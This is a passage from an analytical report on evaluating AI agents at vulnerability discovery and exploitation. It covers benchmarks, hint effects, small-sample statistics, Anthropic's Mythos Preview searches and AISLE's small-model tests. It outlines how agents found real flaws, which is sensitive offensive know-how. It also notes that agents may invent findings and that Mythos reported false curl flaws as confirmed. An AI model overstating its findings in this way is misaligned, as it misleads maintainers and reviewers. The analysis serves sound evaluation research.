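Guidance looks more useful in a second experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had three attempts at each puzzle in each of four scaffolds. The guiding questions raised the success rate in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold, by up to 10 points, and lowered it in none. Guided agents also solved harder puzzles. Claude solved one that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, while no unguided agent solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

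The last column of the table shows how partial scores can mislead. o1-preview answered nearly half of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but captured only 10% of the flags, with or without guidance. These models are all from 2024, so the percentages don't show how agents would do on the same puzzles in late 2026.

Evaluators can also break a task into steps without telling the agent what they are. Wijayadi and colleagues did this when they analyzed finished *CyberBinGym* runs, dividing an exploit into triggering the flaw, corrupting memory, gaining useful control over it, and reaching the goal. On the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, Codex got no further than a crash on two, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 on 13, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3 on 17. So although Kimi exploited nothing in the main test, it usually triggered the flaw before getting stuck.

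Counting steps afterwards doesn't change the run, so it adds detail to an open-ended result without turning it into a guided one. This is especially useful for long tasks, which an agent may get far into without finishing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results in April and May 2026 from a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The meaning of such a score depends on the agent's instructions, because ten completed steps mean much less if the instructions listed them than if the agent worked out the route itself.

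A step count is also an imperfect measure of progress. The steps are unlikely to be equally hard, so an agent that completes 16 of 32 may be much less than halfway to finishing. An agent that finds a shorter route than the evaluators expected may get less credit than it deserves.

### When a hint does not help

A hint can lead an agent to try something harder than what it would have found by itself. The best example is *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the zero-day setting, an agent gets the address of a running application and eight acceptable goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table. In the one-day setting, it also gets the short description of the flaw from the US government's public database.

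The researchers ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, five times in each setting. Their results section reports best success rates of 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but their introduction assigns the 13% to the one-day setting, so these figures need some caution. Even if they are correct, the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of guidance, because each is the best of three scaffolds and the two may come from different scaffolds.

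One scaffold, the general-purpose AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without the description, it sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one described. These attacks counted as successes because the scoring accepts any route to any of the eight goals. A description can therefore hurt the agent's results if it leads the agent to concentrate on a difficult flaw and miss an easier one.

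The paper's example is a payroll application. The description concerned a flaw in one page, but AutoGPT got in through an easier flaw in the login form. The case study places this run in the one-day setting, so AutoGPT found the easier flaw even though it had the description. The example therefore only partly supports the explanation. It shows that an easier flaw existed, which is the main thing the explanation requires, but it doesn't show a description leading the agent astray.

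The same thing is unlikely to happen on *CyberGym*, where only the intended flaw is meant to count and ignoring the description rarely helps. The same hint could raise the score on one benchmark and lower it on the other purely because the scoring rules differ.

Hints can also change which attacks succeed. Another of the three scaffolds, T-Agent, had a tool that automatically looks for a common type of database flaw. The share of its successful attacks that read the secret database table fell from 68% without descriptions to 30% with them. This is probably because T-Agent relied on the tool when it had no descriptions, and the descriptions suggested other attacks.

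Extra information may also have little effect because the agent already has it in another form. Wijayadi and colleagues ran agents on 50 *CyberBinGym* tasks with and without a description of the flaw. With the description, Kimi's rate of valid crash inputs rose from 64% to 70%, and it completed one exploit. Codex's crash rate fell from 90% to 86%, and its exploit rate fell from 24% to 20%. The benchmark normally also gives agents the repaired program, and comparing it with the old one can reveal much of what a description would. Codex also had little room to improve on crashes, since it had failed on only five of the 50 tasks without the description.

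The logs show that descriptions helped in particular tasks. One description sent Codex straight to the flawed part of an image library, which it otherwise reached only after exploring unrelated formats. Another led Kimi to an old decompression routine and then to a working exploit. Without the description, Kimi pursued other ideas and failed both tests. Since the overall rates barely changed, losses elsewhere must have offset gains like these, and some of those losses were probably bad luck.

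### How little 20 tasks can settle

Chance is a serious problem in these comparisons because they include so few tasks. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex the repaired program, its exploit rate rose from 10% to 25%, which was an increase from two successes to five on 20 tasks.

An exact paired test shows how strong this evidence is. The test ignores the tasks where the result was the same in both conditions and looks only at the ones that changed. If the hint made no difference, each changed task would be as likely to change from failure to success as the other way round, like a coin toss. The most favourable case for the hint is that Codex kept both of its original successes and gained three more. The chance that three tosses all come out the same way, either way, is

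**p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25**

If three tasks changed, a worthless hint would give a result this one-sided a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). Researchers usually want p below 0.05 for statistical significance. The other possibilities give even weaker evidence that the hint helped. If Codex lost one of its two original successes and gained four new ones, p is 0.375, and if it lost both and gained five, p is about 0.45.

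An agent that loses no tasks has to gain at least six for p to fall below 0.05 (six gives about 0.03). Codex gained three tasks and lost none out of 20, so it would reach that level if the pattern continued over 40 tasks. A small test would often give the present result by chance even if the hint had no effect, but also if the hint were useful, so the result doesn't show that the hint is useless.

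The same test gives fairly good evidence that the hint helps Codex produce crashes, but the evidence that it helps with exploits is weak. Given the repaired program, Codex produced valid crash inputs for 18 of the 20 tasks, up from 11 without it. If those 18 include all 11 earlier successes, p is about 0.016. Codex failed on only two tasks with the hint, so it can have lost at most two of the earlier successes, which would make p about 0.065.

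There is also good reason to expect a large effect on crashes, because an agent that has both the flawed and repaired programs can get feedback by running a version of the benchmark's differential test before submitting anything. It can also compare the programs to help locate the flaw. In one task, Codex did this and found which pointer the developers had corrected. Without the repaired program, the agent never got beyond a broad survey of possible inputs.

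Repeated runs give another reason for caution. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. A single run exploited 11.7% of the tasks on average, and at least one of the three runs exploited 25%. If these are the same 20 tasks as in the comparison, and the run with five exploits was one of the three, then the other two runs produced only two exploits in total. A typical run with the repaired program would then exploit hardly more than the 10% exploited without it. The average crash rate in the repeated runs was 68.3%, also closer to the 55% without the repaired program than to the 90% with it. The two sets of tasks may differ, but several runs in each condition would remove this kind of doubt.

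The researchers examined the logs of all 26 successful exploits from the main test and judged that in 17 of them, a difference between the two programs had pointed the agent directly to the flaw it used. In seven more, the comparison influenced the search in some other way, and in two the connection was unclear. This is good evidence that agents use the repaired program, but it doesn't show how many of the 26 would have failed without it, since the comparison may well have led an agent to a flaw it would have found anyway.

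The comparison of descriptions on 50 tasks is also inconclusive. Kimi gained crash inputs on a net three tasks and Codex lost them on a net two, so p is at least 0.25 for Kimi and 0.5 for Codex. These results don't show that descriptions help Kimi or hurt Codex.

### Feedback in ordinary programming

Hints also matter outside security. In ordinary programming, they often come as feedback on an attempt. In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development*, the agent has an hour to write control software from a specification. The software might control a pump that fills a tank, or a pressure vessel with a safety door. It then runs on a simulated chip connected to a simulated tank or vessel, and hidden tests check how it behaves.

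In two of the four settings, the agent can submit only once. In one of these it lacks the usual testing tools, and in the other it can test its work as much as it likes before submitting. In the remaining two settings, the agent can submit repeatedly. After each attempt, it learns only whether it passed in one setting, and gets details of what went wrong in the other. Each model attempted each of the five tasks three times, so the table gives passes out of 15.

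| Model | One submission, no test tools | Own tests only | Pass or fail | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

Letting the agents test their own work raised the total from just 37 passes to 39, probably because an agent tests only what it has thought of. In the simplest task, a pump has to switch on when the tank is below one level, switch off above a higher one, and stay as it is in between. An agent can check both levels, pass its own tests, and still get the behaviour in between wrong.

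Feedback from the hidden tests helped more, but part of that gain came from the extra submissions. An agent that learns only that it has failed can keep making changes and resubmitting until something works. The last two settings best isolate the effect of guidance, because both allow repeated submissions within the hour and differ only in how much the agent learns from each. Between them, the total rose from 48 passes to 56, an effect of about 8 points.

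These samples are also small, with 15 runs per setting. The researchers calculate that two pass rates would usually need to differ by 44 to 49 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest gain from the own-tests setting to the detailed-feedback setting was 40 points, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so no single model's result is convincing by itself. The overall pattern is somewhat more persuasive because four models gained and none lost, although they all worked on the same five tasks.

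Models in the middle of the range gained most from feedback from the hidden tests. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs without it, so it had almost nothing to gain, and the smallest model passed none however much feedback it received. Codex's results with descriptions in *CyberBinGym* fit the same pattern, since it was already near the top of the scale. The effect of guidance on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on that model's successor, because a stronger model may no longer need the hint or may be the first that can use it.

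## Searching real software for unknown flaws without hints

When evaluators ask an agent to find unknown flaws, they can't leak the answers to it, but they also don't know how many flaws it should have found. Much of the published evidence comes from two searches that Anthropic ran with its own models.

### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Carlini and colleagues put Claude in a virtual machine with the latest versions of open-source projects. Claude had ordinary command-line utilities, Python, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on using them and no harness for finding vulnerabilities. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the team had validated more than 500 high-severity flaws. Some had gone unnoticed for decades in projects that others had fuzzed for years.

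The team doesn't state how many projects it searched, how many runs it made, what they cost, or how many of Claude's reports its reviewers rejected, so readers can't calculate a success rate from this count. The count still shows that the agent can find serious flaws without being told where they are.

In three runs, the agent chose its own method. In the Ghostscript run described earlier, it found an old fix in the commit history. *AIがゼロデイ脆弱性を発見する時代へ Claudeは500件超の脆弱性をどうやって見つけたか*, by かわさき, explains that this fix had added a bounds check, which stops a program from going past the end of its allotted memory. Claude inferred that the code had been vulnerable without the check, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one where the check was still missing. It then made a file that crashed the program there.

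An old fix is the kind of hint an evaluator gives an agent in a one-day test. Here the agent found the fix by itself, and the fix was for a related flaw, so the agent still had to see the connection.

In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing and reading the code failed, as they had in Ghostscript. Claude then searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse, and found a place where the program joined several pieces of text without checking that they would fit. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because many conditions have to hold first. CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, and Claude worked out from the compression method how to produce data that wasn't. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF and still miss this flaw, because triggering it takes a particular sequence of operations.

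According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026), the maintainers have since patched all three flaws. But the team picked these runs because they succeeded, so the runs don't show how often an agent thinks of a third approach after two have failed. かわさき also notes that the team credits the three examples to "Claude" without naming a version, and suggests that the work may have begun with earlier models.

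### A goal without a method

Some news reports confused the lack of instructions with the lack of a goal. A copy on the aggregator Briefly has what seems to be an early wording of Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, in which the model "was not explicitly told to search for the security flaws" and flagged them on its own. Fortune evidently changed the sentence. In the current text, Nolan (2026) cites Logan Graham, the head of the Anthropic team, as saying that the researchers gave the model the goal of finding flaws in selected software and that it chose its own methods.

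The current version agrees with Carlini and colleagues, who say only that they withheld special instructions on using the tools. The confusion probably started with the first press report, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, which used the easily misread phrases "little to no prompting" and "no specific instructions". Under the title *Anthropic Launches New Model That Spots Zero Days*, SoylentNews reposted an article that cited Axios for the claim that nobody had prompted the model to look for flaws.

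The Opus 4.6 search measured what a model can do when somebody asks it to find flaws and lets it decide how. It didn't examine whether a model would look for vulnerabilities unasked, which would reveal something about its inclinations. Agents without a goal may do very little, as most of those Kozachek and Srivastava tested did.

### Who guided Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and limited access to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the search procedure in much more detail than the February team did. The guidance came from the evaluators, the scaffold and the model itself.

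The evaluators choose a project and put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. They start the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They don't tell the model what kind of flaw to look for or where to look.

The agent chooses its own method. It typically reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to test for it, adding debugging code where that helps. It finishes with either a bug report that includes a proof of concept or a statement that it found no bug. The second option matters because an agent required to report a flaw has a reason to invent one.

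Before the search, the model rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The scaffold then starts agents on the highest-rated files, works down the list, and asks each agent to focus on a different file. Otherwise, hundreds of agents could find the same bug.

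Each agent therefore starts with a hint about location, which is fairly narrow if the project has a thousand files. In a benchmark, such a hint comes from somebody who knows where the flaw is, but here nobody knows, and most of the files presumably yield no flaws. The system as a whole is still searching open-endedly, although each agent starts from a given place.

A simple calculation shows what the ranking contributes. Suppose a project has *N* files, one of them contains a flaw, each run costs *c*, and an agent assigned to the right file finds the flaw with probability *q*. A search of every file costs *N* × *c* and finds the flaw with probability *q*, whatever the order. If the flawed file is in position *r* on the list, the search reaches it after spending

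**cost = r × c**

The ranking saves money by making *r* small. At $20 a run, searching 1,117 files, the median for projects in *CyberGym*, would cost about $22,000. If the ranking put the flawed file in the top tenth, the search would reach it for at most about $2,200. But an evaluator who stops partway down the list will miss any flaw in a file the model rated too low, unless an agent that started in another file also examines that one.

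Carlini and colleagues don't report a search in random order or one without assigned files, so it isn't clear how much the ranking helped. A success under this procedure is good evidence of what the model can do with this scaffold and many runs, but weaker evidence of what a single agent can do with a whole project. Assigning a file is still a much less specific hint than showing the model the flawed code itself, as the security company AISLE did with small models.

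At the end, another Mythos Preview agent checks whether each bug report is "real and interesting", a standard the evaluators set. This can remove trivial bugs, but a second copy of the same model may share the first one's misunderstandings. Professional reviewers then check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

The amount of human help varied when the team moved on to exploits. For the operating system FreeBSD, the researchers used the same scaffold and added only a request to write exploits so that they could rank the bugs. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced a working attack on a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server, with no human involved after the request. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. For web browsers, Mythos Preview found and combined several flaws by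 itself, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe, so the final attacks were not fully autonomous.

### Results per attempt

Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. It grades each run's worst crash on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program executes next). Agents in this test know the entry point, so they have more information than an agent given only a project.

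| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a low-tier crash at about 8.5% of the entry points and took complete control at 0.14%. The older models caused crashes at just under 4%. Since all three models attempted the same targets, the comparison is fairly convincing. Nobody knows how many of the 7,000 entry points lead to a flaw, so the percentages don't measure sensitivity. They may also overstate the number of separate flaws, since one flaw can be reachable from several entry points.

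The team also reported that the model couldn't exploit some of the flaws it found. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. It did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a serious memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to produce a working exploit.

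A success rate can also depend on which targets the model selects. In a guided test, the researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws and asked it to choose the ones that looked exploitable. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. As a share of the full list, that could be little more than 20%. Which rate better reflects the model's ability depends on whether the other 60 flaws were unexploitable or the model misjudged some of them.

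### The $50 flaw

The worst flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an outsider remotely crash almost any machine running it. Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and the run that found this flaw cost under $50. They point out that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

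In effect, $50 is the price of a guided run. It is what the flaw would cost somebody who already knew which file to give the agent and that this attempt would work. For a search, the relevant figure is

**cost per finding = cost of all the runs ÷ number of findings**

The 1,000 runs also produced "several dozen more findings". If that means about 40, each cost around $500 on average, but most were less serious. Somebody who cared only about the worst flaw would have paid nearly $20,000 for the whole search. The search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several important vulnerabilities, including a 16-year-old flaw that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit.

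Even the $20,000 is an uncertain guide to the cost of finding another such flaw. If the 1,000 runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, one success would be consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000 (a 95% interval). At $20 a run, the expected cost of finding one such flaw would then be between about $3,600 and $790,000. This interval is only a rough indication of the uncertainty, because the agents had different files and the runs weren't really interchangeable. None of these figures includes the cost of the people who check the findings, who may well have become the scarcer resource.

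### What outsiders have confirmed

When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of almost all of them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the unpublished reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the document existed in April. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, a hash proves nothing about a document's contents, and the document could even be empty.

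The team's main evidence about the unpublished findings came from outside contractors, who reviewed 198 reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The team calculated that if this agreement held for the rest, it had found over 1,000 more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

Later checks of the model's severity ratings were less favourable. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be both real and at least high in severity, which is 69% of the real ones. The April sample may have included flaws with lower ratings, so the figures aren't strictly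 comparable, but the ratings clearly needed more correction than the first review suggested.

*Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an analysis by Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security. Echo compared the model's severity ratings with independent scores and maintainers' judgments for 27 findings listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model's rating agreed for 13 findings, was too high for 13, and was too low for one. Only one of its eight critical ratings was confirmed.

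One of the eight concerned Temporal Server, a program for managing long-running tasks. Its maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The source code may not show who is likely to have such a credential, so a model that has only the code can understand the error but misjudge how dangerous it is. A sample of 27 is small, but it tests severity better than agreement among reviewers who, like the model, may not know how people deploy the software.

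Echo also argues that the findings sent for review were probably not a random sample. If reviewers received the most promising ones first, the 90% rate could overstate the accuracy of the more than 21,000 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had checked.

Patches take longer to appear than other evidence, but they come from people with no stake in the model. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, found only 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic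 had claimed 88 published advisories. The ledger didn't include the FreeBSD flaw, which was the best documented one in April.

By 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, disclosures had risen to 5,087 in 680 projects and patches to 629, or 12% of disclosures. These totals cover several Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. Many of the unpatched flaws may be real, since maintainers have limited time and Anthropic was adding reports quickly. The number of findings that maintainers have "acknowledged" is easier to misread, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* uses the word to mean only that a maintainer has responded, possibly to say that the bug isn't real.

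The best outside confirmation for Opus 4.6 comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described attacks on browsers and operating systems by an unreleased model. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, citing Anthropic's account, reports that Google had assigned 62 CVE identifiers to the Chrome flaws and patched them. Those findings can't confirm what a different model did in April, but they make it harder to dismiss the earlier claims as invention.

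Mythos Preview's results on curl, a program for transferring data over networks, are a counterexample. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, with the lowest severity rating. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. Other AI tools had already helped to remove 200 to 300 bugs from curl, so there may have been little left to find. The four rejected reports are a stronger criticism than the low total, because the earlier searches don't explain why the model called false findings confirmed.

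### CyberGym's search of 431 projects

Wang and colleagues did an earlier, smaller search with publicly available models and counted the flaws more openly. They ran OpenHands on the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which contain 1,748 programs to test, and gave the agents only the code, as at Level 0 of *CyberGym*.

GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, caused 56. Wang and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed seven distinct, previously unknown flaws from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the total was 25. GPT-5 caused about two and a half crashes for each distinct flaw, so Anthropic's 595 low-tier crashes may not amount to 595 vulnerabilities.

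Guided runs can also uncover unknown flaws. Other agents had already found nine by accident while trying to reproduce known flaws from descriptions. Those nine had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

Wang and colleagues give a total of 34 in the abstract, but in the introduction they count 10 accidental discoveries and "an additional 25", which would make 35. The detailed account has 9 accidental discoveries and 25 others, which matches the abstract. The introduction's 10 is probably an uncorrected earlier count, like its figure of 17 incomplete repairs, which is 18 in the abstract and the detailed account.

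The overlap between the models gives a rough idea of how much they missed. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven flaws, or 57%. If it was equally good at finding all the flaws within reach, its own 22 would also be about 57% of the total:

**estimated total = 7 × 22 ÷ 4 ≈ 39**

By this estimate, both models missed about 14 flaws. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which can't be true. Both models are more likely to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With only four shared flaws, the estimate could also be far off by chance.

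GPT-5 did better in both the search and the benchmark, so Wang and colleagues conclude that *CyberGym* is "a reliable proxy" for real-world ability. This is plausible, but two models are far too few to establish it.

### Logic flaws with and without the rule

These counts don't show how much better an agent would do with a hint. Evaluators can't measure this for unknown flaws, because nobody has a correct hint to give. A later Anthropic study, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), made the comparison using known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. The study tested four methods and found that the simplest worked best.

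Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test that used 21 old bugs in four software projects. In blind runs, Claude Mythos 5 got only the unpatched source code and had to work out the rule itself. In informed runs, it also got the rule. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and an input counted if the unpatched and patched versions gave different results. Each method had three runs per bug.

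| Method | Blind, out of 21 | Informed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis and tests it, much as in the earlier searches. Guidance raised the success rate by 43 percentage points with this method and by 62 with informal proofs. The 43-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact paired test gives a p-value between about 0.004 and 0.012, depending on whether the informed runs failed on one of the cases that had succeeded earlier. Stating the rule tells the agent what counts as wrong behaviour, while for a memory error a crash would show this automatically.

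The symbolic execution results show that a scaffold can obscure a model's ability. Symbolic execution uses mathematical formulas to work out which inputs lead a program down which path. With the rule supplied, the model found 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. An evaluator who tried only this method could easily have concluded that the model was poor at finding logic bugs.

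Anthropic also ran blind code reviews with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Of the nine bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

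## The dispute over small models that were shown the flawed code

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognize the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE gave these models the flawed function, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it. AISLE sells an AI system that uses models from several developers to find and repair vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need one restricted model.

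### What AISLE tested

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE extracted each flawed function from its program and sent it to eight models. Each model got one request and had no tools, so it couldn't look at other files or run anything. Most were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (learned numbers) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

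The FreeBSD function copies data from a network packet into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. Fort told the models that the function handles network data and that the packet sets the length. All eight found the flaw, and most of them worked out roughly how much space was left, so they weren't just guessing that the code was vulnerable.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. It involves numbers that wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum, so comparing two of them can give the wrong answer. Fort showed the models the flawed code and often hinted at how to find the flaw, for example by advising them to consider wraparound. Even so, his grades ranged from A+ for GPT-OSS-120b, which explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the right repair, to F for Qwen3 32B, which called the code robust.

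In a third test, more than 25 models read a short Java program that looks open to attack but discards the dangerous input before using it. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 recognized this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-4.1 models didn't. Fort describes the result as close to "inverse scaling", with small models beating large ones. The larger GPT-OSS-120b also failed, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed, and one program that was probably in the models' training data can't establish a trend.

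Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model," using "system" to mean everything that chooses the code, checks the reports and deals with maintainers. He acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an unaided scan, but argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search and give a model similar context.

Others repeated the result less carefully. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller models, but the sentence doesn't mention that the models were shown the flawed code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* explains that Fort used snippets and reports a later test on repaired code, but its headline conveys neither point.

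### Three probabilities

The objection to AISLE's conclusion is easiest to see as a product of probabilities. For a search to produce a useful report of a particular flaw, three things have to happen:

**P(useful report) = P(reach the code) × P(recognize the flaw, once there) × P(pick out the report, once made)**

The last probability depends on how well the system distinguishes flawed code from sound code, because nobody may read the report of a real flaw if the system also reports thousands of false ones.

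Fort's tests on the two functions measured only the second probability, because he had set the first to 1 and there were no other reports to sort through. A model that always recognizes the flaw when shown it could still have a low overall rate. If it reached the right code 10% of the time and reviewers picked out half of its correct reports, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 5%. In the Mythos Preview search, the system had to reach the right code, recognize the flaw and pick out the correct reports.

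Fort's point about scaffolds is a partial answer. A scaffold can split a program into functions and give each one to a model with some context. But it would also do this for thousands of sound functions, and it couldn't write a hint about wraparound for the one function where wraparound matters unless something had already flagged that function as suspicious.

After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions.

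| Model | Flaw reported in flawed version | Repaired version judged sound | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired one. Their sensitivity (the share of real flaws flagged) was therefore 100%, and their specificity (the share of sound code left unflagged) was 33%. If one of these models, chosen at random, were equally likely to be shown either version, a reported flaw would raise the probability that the code was flawed from 50% to only 60%.

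Kimi K2's results show why a test also needs sound code. It did well on both flawed functions but reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function every time, so some of its success may come from a tendency to call code vulnerable. Qwen3 32B was better at accepting the repaired function but also accepted the flawed OpenBSD one. Only GPT-OSS-120b did well on all three functions, but it wrongly called the harmless Java program critical.

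The repaired function is unusually hard to recognize as sound, since it looks almost the same as the flawed one. Fort notes that the prompt may also have encouraged the models to find a flaw. The rate of 12 in 18 is therefore probably much higher than it would be on ordinary files. Fort thinks the result supports his view, because it shows that the system has to catch the model's errors. That is reasonable, but his first study didn't test any system that did so.

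### One real flaw in 35,000 files

Even a model with a far lower false-alarm rate can bury a real finding. Suppose that an operating system kernel has 35,000 files, that one of them contains a flaw, and that a model reads them all. Suppose also that it always flags the flawed file and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are hypothetical, but 1% is a modest one:

**false alarms = 0.01 × 34,999 ≈ 350**

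**share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ 351 ≈ 0.3%**

A reviewer who spent half an hour on each report would need more than four working weeks to read them all. At the rate measured in the repaired-code test, the model would raise about 23,000 false alarms. To raise only one false alarm alongside the one real finding, it could flag no more than about one in 35,000 unflawed files.

If the kernel had more flaws, a larger share of the alarms would be real. With 100 flawed files and the same rates, 100 of the 449 alarms would be real, or 22%. Old kernels contain many unknown bugs, so a broad scan can be worthwhile even if it would be a poor way to find one particular flaw.

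A second check also helps. If it rejected 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real findings, the 350 false alarms would fall to 35, with a 10% risk of losing the one real flaw. This works best if the check is independent of the model, such as testing whether the program crashes.

### A scanner that reads every file

AISLE replied with nano-analyzer, a program that doesn't have to decide where to look because it sends every source file in a project through the same three stages. Fort describes it in *System Over Model*. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does and where outside data enters. The program then requests a list of any flaws in the file. Each finding goes through several rounds of review meant to reject it, with a text search of the whole project available. A final request settles doubtful cases.

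The scanner has no agent loop. The model doesn't choose what to read next, and the scanner never runs the program, so it can't test a suspected flaw by trying to cause a crash. Reading everything raises the probability of reaching the flawed code to 1 in the product of probabilities, but it leaves far more reports to sort at the end.

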